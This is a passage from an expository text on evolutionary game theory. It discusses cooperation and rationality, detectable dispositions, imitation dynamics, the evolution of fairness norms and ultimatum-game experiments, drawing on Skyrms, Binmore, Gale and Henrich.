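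The objection can also be about payoffs rather than choices. Barrett and colleagues observe that cooperating isn't irrational if you care enough about your partner. But if the payoffs in the table are meant to measure everything a player cares about, a game in which cooperation is rational is not a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Skyrms answers that one can often analyse the same case in both ways. He takes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and a defector earns 4 from a cooperator, who gets 1. After each round there is a 60 per cent chance of another. If the players use either Tit for Tat or constant defection, their total payoffs are:

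| | Against Tit for Tat | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for Tat** | 7.5 | 4 |
| **Always defect** | 7 | 5 |

The repeated game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with correlated acts when viewed round by round, but a stag hunt when viewed as a whole, because each strategy is the best reply to itself and neither is dominated. Tit for Tat spreads if more than two thirds of the population use it, and defection takes over if fewer do. Skyrms finds it useful to view the same behaviour both ways.

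Binmore's reply is therefore convincing for repeated games, where a far-sighted player would choose Tit for Tat among others who use it. It explains less about siblings or clones, because no animal there chooses a strategy for the larger game. Skyrms says that the real players in evolutionary game theory are the strategies, which persist while individuals come and go. This is why an argument that Binmore rejects for people works for genes. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), Binmore recalls that when his mother asked "Suppose everybody behaved like that?", he silently objected that he was not everybody. But a gene for helping siblings has copies in many animals, and its success depends on how its carriers treat one another.

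The two sides agree about which behaviour survives and disagree about whether to call it irrational. One could avoid the word by redefining the payoffs so that whatever evolves is the rational choice, but then the claim that selection never favours irrational acts would be true by definition. Binmore himself makes a similar complaint in *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), arguing that economists can describe any consistent behaviour as the pursuit of some goal, but that doing so is worthwhile only if the goal also predicts behaviour in new situations. The numbered argument requires only that a helper would leave more offspring if it alone stopped helping.

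### Dispositions that others can detect

Partners may respond to what they expect an individual to do, which gives an advantage to dispositions that a calculating individual would abandon when the time came to act on them. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as anger and guilt bind people to acts that go against their immediate interest. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari turned the idea into an evolutionary model, in which individuals choose rationally according to their own preferences but their reproductive success depends on material payoffs. Selection can therefore favour preferences that differ from those payoffs.

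Suppose a neighbour can raid an animal's food store and take 4 units. If the owner retaliates, it loses another 1 and the raider loses 6. After a raid, retaliation only adds to the owner's loss, so an owner that decides case by case by comparing gains and losses never retaliates. Its neighbours raid it every time, and it loses 4 in each raid. An owner that always retaliates would lose 5 in a raid, but a neighbour that knows this will not raid it, because the neighbour would end up 2 worse off, so the owner loses nothing.

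If neighbours can't tell the two types apart, whether they raid depends on how common retaliators are. Neighbours benefit from raiding as long as fewer than two thirds of owners retaliate, so when retaliators are rare, they are raided like everyone else and do worse than owners who don't retaliate. If more than two thirds retaliated, raids would stop and the two types would do equally well, but drift could then reduce the number of retaliators until neighbours benefited from raiding again.

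Retaliation can spread even if neighbours don't always recognise retaliators. While retaliators are rare, neighbours raid any owner whose type they don't recognise. If they recognise a retaliator with probability *d*, it loses 5(1 − *d*) on average. When *d* exceeds 0.2, this is less than the 4 that a non-retaliator loses, so in this example retaliation would spread if neighbours recognised retaliators one time in four.

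When neighbours can recognise retaliators, fakes can spread. An owner that looks like a retaliator but never retaliates deters the same neighbours, and loses 4 instead of 5 when raided, so fakes increase at the expense of real retaliators. Once fakes make up more than a third of the owners that look dangerous, raiding such owners becomes worthwhile, and looking dangerous no longer protects anyone. Impostors undermine green-beard altruism in much the same way.

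Robert Frank thought that two things limit faking. Some signs of emotion, such as certain facial movements, are hard to produce at will. People can also examine a partner, though whether this is worthwhile depends on how common cheats are. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose a cooperator can give up 0.6 to make sure of finding another cooperator, which leaves it 2.4. If it takes a partner at random, it earns on average 3 times the share of cooperators in the population. Checking is therefore worthwhile when fewer than 80 per cent cooperate. Cooperators then find each other, defectors are left with each other and earn 1, and cooperation spreads. Above 80 per cent, cooperators stop checking and defectors spread. The population therefore settles at about 80 per cent cooperators, with enough cheats left to make checking worthwhile.

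Binmore rejects this approach, which he calls the "transparent disposition fallacy". He doubts that rational people have the willpower to commit themselves irrevocably, and that others can read their faces well enough to know when they have. If faces were that easy to read, he says, nobody could act for a living or play poker. Darwin considered and rejected the idea that people can't conceal their emotions, and newspapers often report successful deceit. Binmore adds that even perfect transparency wouldn't make cooperation rational in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If players could visibly commit themselves to cooperate only with others who had made the same commitment, it would be rational to do so, but they would be playing a different game in which they choose commitments.

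His last point is correct, and it repeats the reply about correlation. The doubt about willpower matters less for animals, or for people in a rage, because an inherited disposition doesn't need willpower. The point about deceit is harder to dismiss. It shows that detection is imperfect, but the raiding example needs only partial detection, as long as fakes are rare or hard to produce. Experiments would have to show how well people or animals detect one another's dispositions, and the answer may differ from one sign to another.

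Detection can also rely on behaviour instead of faces. In a 2004 model that Skyrms describes, Rufus Johnstone and Redouan Bshary showed that an animal may gain by fighting harder than a single contest justifies, because a reputation for fighting hard makes later contests easier to win. Since observers judge an animal by how it fights, one that faked this disposition would have to fight as hard as one that had it.

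Faking a signal also matters less in some games than in others. Skyrms describes Arthur Robson's idea of a secret handshake, in which mutants in a population of defectors give a signal, cooperate with anyone who returns it and defect against everyone else. The mutants do as well against defectors as defectors do, and better with each other, so they spread. A new mutant that gives the signal but defects can then invade in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in a stag hunt, where nothing does better against cooperators than cooperating. Cooperation in a stag hunt therefore survives even if the signal stops working.

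### Behaving as if rational

Biologists often describe animals as if they pursued a goal. The philosopher Elliott Sober called this the heuristic of personification. According to the heuristic, a trait will evolve if and only if a rational individual that wanted to maximise its fitness would choose it. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, tested the heuristic on pairs of relatives playing the donation game, asking which goal would lead two rational players to an equilibrium that matches what selection produces.

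The table shows the value of each act between siblings under three goals, assuming a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and a relatedness of 1/2.

| Goal | If the sibling helps: help / don't | If the sibling doesn't: help / don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Own payoff** | 2 / 3 | −1 / 0 |
| **Own payoff plus half the sibling's** | 3 / 2.5 | 0.5 / 0 |
| **Half own payoff, plus half of what it would be if the sibling did the same** | 2 / 1.5 | 0.5 / 0 |

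A player that cares only about its own payoff never helps, but altruism does evolve among these siblings, so the heuristic fails with that goal. With either of the other two goals, helping is better by 0.5, which is *rb* − *c*, whatever the sibling does. Okasha and Martens proved that rational choice with these goals matches selection exactly whenever the effects of help add up. The second goal is a version of Hamilton's inclusive fitness. The third comes from the payoffs Grafen used in 1979 and includes what a player would earn if its partner acted as it does.

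Both goals lead to the same choices in this game, so an observer can't tell from an animal's behaviour which of them it acts as if it had. One goal amounts to caring about a sibling, and the other gives half its weight to what would happen if everyone did the same.

The two goals favour different acts when the effect of an act depends on the partner's behaviour, as it did for sibling Hawks and Doves of fixed type. Adding half the sibling's payoff wrongly predicted that Hawks would survive, while Grafen's payoffs predicted the outcome correctly. Skyrms gives an example with clones in which the first method predicts a mixture of cooperators and defectors, although selection leaves only cooperators.

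A goal that reproduces the outcome of selection exists in this case too, but the theorist has to know how the animals meet to find it. Assigning the animals a goal is then a way to calculate what selection will do, as Hamilton's rule is. This method fails for the feeble twin, which survives among unrelated players who meet at random. Scissors earns more against every opponent, so no weight on relatedness can make the twin the better choice.

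Even where the description fits, it holds only under the conditions in which the behaviour evolved. Suppose an animal inherits a rule to help its nestmates, which have always been its siblings. If a flood scatters the young and it ends up in a nest with a stranger, it will help the stranger, lowering its own fitness by 1 each time without benefiting its relatives. An animal that pursued its inclusive fitness, and knew who its companion was, would stop helping.

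## What a theory without reasoning can say about people

People can notice that a companion is not a relative, ask themselves what they want, and change how they act, unlike the animal that goes on helping a stranger in its nest. But they also copy one another, learn from their mistakes and keep habits whose purpose they have never considered. Evolutionary game theory describes this less deliberate behaviour. Its supporters think that makes it a better theory of people than classical game theory, while its critics think it leaves out deliberate reasoning, which they consider most important.

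### Equilibrium without reasoning

Maynard Smith found it paradoxical that game theory proved easier to apply to biology than to economics. Li Richter and Lehtonen think this is mainly because biologists don't have to assume a rational actor. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, J. McKenzie Alexander extends the argument to people. People often don't meet the assumptions of classical game theory, but neither do insects, and evolutionary game theory explains their behaviour. Reasoning may therefore matter less to equilibrium than economists supposed.

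*The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) describes two interpretations of equilibrium that Nash gave only in his doctoral thesis. In one, perfectly rational people who know a game's structure play it once. If there is a single rational prediction of what they will do, everyone can work it out. That prediction must be a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise someone who knew it would gain by doing something else. This argument fails when a game has several equilibria, since nobody can deduce which one the others expect.

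Nash called the other interpretation, in which members of large populations learn from experience, "mass action". Each position in the game has its own population. Suppose that in Matching Pennies one population wins when the coins match and the other when they differ. If 60 per cent of the second population show heads, members of the first win 60 per cent of the time with heads and 40 per cent with tails, so they learn to show heads. Members of the second then do better with tails. The frequencies can stay constant only if half of each population shows heads, which is the Nash equilibrium, although no individual has to randomise.

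Nash assumed that the frequencies would be constant and did not show that learning makes them so. In Kuhn and colleagues' seminar, Jörgen Weibull considered people who switch only between strategies already in use. He assumed that whenever some strategies earn more than average, at least one of them gains users. If every strategy is in use at the start, any state the population settles into is a Nash equilibrium. But it may never settle, as in the endless cycles of Rock–Paper–Scissors.

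### From inheritance to imitation

When people learn strategies from one another instead of inheriting them, a theorist has to explain what the payoff measures and why a higher payoff makes a strategy spread.

In Karl Schlag's 1998 model, people compare their last payoff with that of someone they pick at random. If the other person earned more, they adopt that person's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Schlag showed that this rule produces the replicator equation.

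The Hawk–Dove game shows why. Suppose the prize is worth 4, an injury subtracts 10, 20 per cent of people play Hawk, and each unit of difference in payoff adds 1 percentage point to the chance of switching. Single comparisons can mislead, since a Hawk who was just injured may copy a Dove, and a Dove who just got nothing may copy a Hawk. But because the chance of switching is proportional to the difference in payoff, luck cancels out over many comparisons, leaving the difference between the average payoffs, 2.6 for Hawk and 1.6 for Dove. Doves look at Hawks in 16 per cent of comparisons (0.8 × 0.2), and Hawks look at Doves equally often, so the share of Hawks rises by 0.16 percentage points per round, as much as it rose per generation among animals that inherit their strategies.

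Other kinds of learning lead to the same equation. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, derive it from a model in which people judge their strategy against an aspiration level. Skyrms (1999), in *Reply to critics*, defends it as a model of cultural change through imitation.

Some learning rules lead elsewhere, and William Sandholm's book *Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics* (2010) gives a general method for finding out where. A learning rule determines how fast users of each strategy switch to each of the others. A strategy's share of the population then changes at the rate people adopt it minus the rate they drop it. The table compares three rules in a Prisoner's Dilemma that starts with everyone cooperating.

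| How people revise their strategy | Resulting dynamics | What happens to universal cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Copy someone who earned more | Replicator | It lasts, because there is no defector to copy |
| Switch to a strategy that would earn more than the population's average | Brown–Nash–von Neumann | Defection appears and spreads |
| Switch to a strategy that would earn more than their own | Smith | Defection appears and spreads |

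The last two rules require people to know what an unused strategy would earn. That extra knowledge doesn't always lead to more rational results. Under both rules, people can keep playing the feeble twin in Rock–Paper–Scissors, which dies out under the replicator equation.

Applying the theory to habits instead of genes also has drawbacks. A habit that makes people rich may spread by imitation even if the rich have fewer children, so a strategy that is stable among imitators need not be one that natural selection would preserve. Alexander adds that the payoff must be something people always want more of and can compare with what others have, such as money or land, which severely limits the problems a theorist can study. Using the utilities of classical game theory would remove this limit but bring back the assumption of highly rational players. Imitation can also mislead people, because a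 strategy's recent success may depend on what others were doing at the time.

Weibull's result partly answers this, because it covers many kinds of imitation besides Schlag's. A theorist can therefore predict that a settled population will be at a Nash equilibrium without knowing exactly how its members copy one another. Predicting which equilibrium the population will reach, or whether it will settle at all, usually requires knowing more about how its members learn.

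### Persistence and justification

In *Evolutionary game theory and the rationalist/behaviorist controversy*, Carr (2012) describes a dispute about the principles of rational choice. Rationalists regard them as standards, like honesty, which remains an ideal however often people lie. Behaviourists think a theory of choice must fit the choices people actually make. Cooperation among animals seems to support the behaviourists, because selection appears to produce it where reasoning fails to.

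Carr illustrates this with imaginary monkeys that inherit a habit of either grooming others or not, and whose payoffs, counted in offspring, form a Prisoner's Dilemma. If these monkeys meet once and at random, selection removes grooming, just as reasoning would. Selection can preserve grooming when groomers tend to meet each other or when the same monkeys meet repeatedly, but in repeated meetings a far-sighted reasoner would groom too. Animal cooperation is therefore weaker evidence against rational choice theory than it first appears.

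We can also learn little from evolutionary stability about what people ought to do. Suppose two people each demand some slices of a ten-slice cake. They get what they ask for if the demands add up to ten or less, and otherwise both get nothing. If everyone demands five, no other demand earns more. But a population can also settle into a mixture in which two thirds demand four and one third demand six. Both types then average four slices, while someone who demands five averages 3.33. In Skyrms's simulations, about 62 per cent of starting points led to everyone demanding five.

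Equal division becomes far more likely if people tend to meet others who make the same demand. Suppose a fifth of each person's meetings are with their own type and the rest are random. In the new mixture of people who demand four and people who demand six, both types still average 4, but a rare person who demands five averages 4.33, so equal division spreads. The model can help explain why equal division is common, but it cannot show that equal division is fair, because the mixture of fours and sixes is just as stable when people meet at random.

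Critics say that an evolutionary explanation of a norm either derives an "ought" from an "is" or hides a value among its assumptions. Alexander replies that the models openly assume people try to serve their own interests as well as they can, and show which norms follow from that. Anyone who shares that aim then has a reason to follow the norm. But in the population where some people demand four and others six, self-interest gives people a reason to accept an unequal custom, not to approve of it.

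Alexander also considers whether such models explain anything. Many histories could lead to the same norm, and only historical evidence can show which one happened. No model is needed to see that a norm has lasted, and showing that fairness could have evolved is less interesting when everyone already knows it exists. Alexander concludes that these explanations are incomplete even in the best cases. A model can still suggest what would end a norm, which past observation alone may not reveal. For example, if reciprocity sustains cooperation, cooperation should decline when people become less likely to meet again, and experimenters can test that.

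### Promises and plans

A theory that also fits bacteria may miss why people cooperate. A woman may help a friend move house because she promised to, without thinking about what she will get in return. A partial reply is that her promise is the proximate explanation for her help, while the ultimate explanation is about why people who keep such promises have not disappeared. Li Richter and Lehtonen also describe a growing body of research in economics on evolutionarily stable preferences. Like Güth and Yaari's model, this research treats selection as acting on what people want, and it allows for both emotion and reasoning in their choices.

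Game theory can also include promises. Nash proposed treating each step of a negotiation as a move in a larger game. Making a promise is then a move, and "keep promises to people who keep theirs" is a strategy whose stability a theorist can test. But to write down the game, the theorist must know which promises people might make, and somebody may think of one the theorist didn't foresee.

People can also change their behaviour together. In the matching game, a few individuals who switch from B to A do worse than the rest, but people could meet, agree to switch on the same day, and all end up better off. An ESS resists changes that start with a few individuals, but it need not resist a plan that everyone adopts at once.

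### Why people refuse unfair offers

Experiments with the ultimatum game test whether evolutionary models can explain behaviour that seems irrational. A proposer offers a responder a share of some money. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares, and if not, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so a proposer should offer as little as possible. In the first experiment, which Werner Güth and colleagues published in 1982, the most common offer was half. Later experiments have regularly found that responders refuse low offers.

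Suppose there are 40 units to divide. A responder who accepts everything gets the same as one who insists on at least 9 when the offer is 9 or more, and gets more when the offer is from 1 to 8, so insisting on 9 is weakly dominated. But if every responder insists on 9, the best offer is 9, and responders never have to refuse. This is a Nash equilibrium, and there is a similar one for every other number from 1 to 40. Game theorists usually reject all but the offer of 1, because the others rest on threats that responders would lose by carrying out. Insisting on 9 also cannot be an ESS, because no weakly dominated strategy can be one.

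Gale and colleagues showed that learning can nevertheless lead a population to such an equilibrium. They began with every offer and every minimum equally common, and applied the replicator equation to proposers and responders separately. At the start, an offer of 20 earns a proposer 10 on average and an offer of 1 earns about 1, so low offers quickly become rare. Responders learn more slowly, because one who accepts everything earns 20.5 on average and one who insists on at least 9 earns nearly as much, 19.6. As low offers disappear, responders have even less reason to lower their minimums. Offers settled at 9, a little over a fifth of the total.

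Gale and colleagues then assumed that some players repeatedly confuse the game with others and learn the wrong strategy. These mistakes keep bringing back low offers, and responders could learn to accept them. The result depended on which side made more mistakes.

| Proposers who misread the game | Responders who misread the game | Most common offer, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9 |
| 1% | 1% | 7 |
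| 1% | 0.1% | 3 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1 |

They expected responders to make more mistakes than proposers, because people take less care when mistakes cost them less. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, give an example with 10 euros. A responder who refuses an offer of 1 euro loses 1 euro. If the responder would have accepted 2 euros, the proposer loses 8 by offering only 1.

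But Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that this difference is not the main reason for the higher offers. Players who make mistakes are equally likely to choose any strategy, so on average they offer, and insist on, about half the money, which raises the population's averages. The same bias drives the results of the 100-player simulations by Rand, Tarnita and colleagues in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*. When Akdeniz and van Veelen let mutants differ from their parents by no more than a tenth of the money, offers fell, and they reached the levels seen in experiments only if selection was so weak that chance largely determined the outcome.

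Models of this kind also predict that zero is the most common minimum and that higher minimums are progressively rarer, but experimenters don't find that pattern. Akdeniz and van Veelen found the same mismatch when they assumed that people are selfish but make errors. Refusals therefore seem to be more than low-stakes mistakes.

In *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000), refusing an offer can benefit the responder because proposers may find out what that responder has accepted before. Suppose there are 10 units to divide and proposers offer 1 to anyone they know nothing about. A responder who insists on 4 gets 4 from proposers who know this and nothing from the rest, while a responder who accepts anything always gets 1. Insisting on 4 is therefore better if more than a quarter of proposers know about it. As with owners who retaliate against raiders,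 a disposition that harms someone in a single encounter can help them when others can detect it.

People also refuse low offers in experiments where nobody learns who they are, possibly because they bring habits from ordinary life, where reputations matter. Gale and colleagues similarly suggest that players start with rules that evolved in everyday bargaining, where the two sides usually have more equal power.

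Experiments in different societies fit this suggestion. In 2001 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues reported on ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. No society behaved as the theory of selfish players predicts, but the societies differed widely. The average offer was 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, where responders hardly ever refused, and 58 per cent among the Lamalera of Indonesia, who hunt whales in large crews. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation outside the family.

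Such differences suggest that people learn local customs rather than all inheriting the same strategy. They are also consistent with a game that has many equilibria, though they don't show that each society is at one. Some responders among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half. In those societies, accepting a large gift can create an obligation to repay it. Gale and colleagues' model can't produce such refusals, because its responders can set only a minimum acceptable offer. To model them, a theorist would have to know what accepting a gift means to the Au and Gnau.

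### How people play other games

People's initial behaviour also matters when they contribute to a common fund. Li Richter and Lehtonen describe experiments by Wang and colleagues in which group members differed in wealth or productivity. Evolutionary models that started from random behaviour often failed to predict what people did, but their predictions improved greatly when the researchers used realistic starting conditions. The models were thus better at predicting how people's behaviour changes than at explaining its starting point.

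Repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas let researchers compare people's behavior more directly with the strategies theorists have studied. In a 2019 study, the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette asked people to design strategies that would play for them. Common choices included Tit for Tat and a strategy that cooperates until its partner defects and then always defects. Few people chose Win–Stay Lose–Shift. The strategies people used to sustain cooperation varied with the payoffs and the chance of another round. Tit for Tat and permanent retaliation can each form a Nash equilibrium when both players use it, but neither is an ESS, because no pure strategy is an ESS in the repeated game when players make no mistakes.
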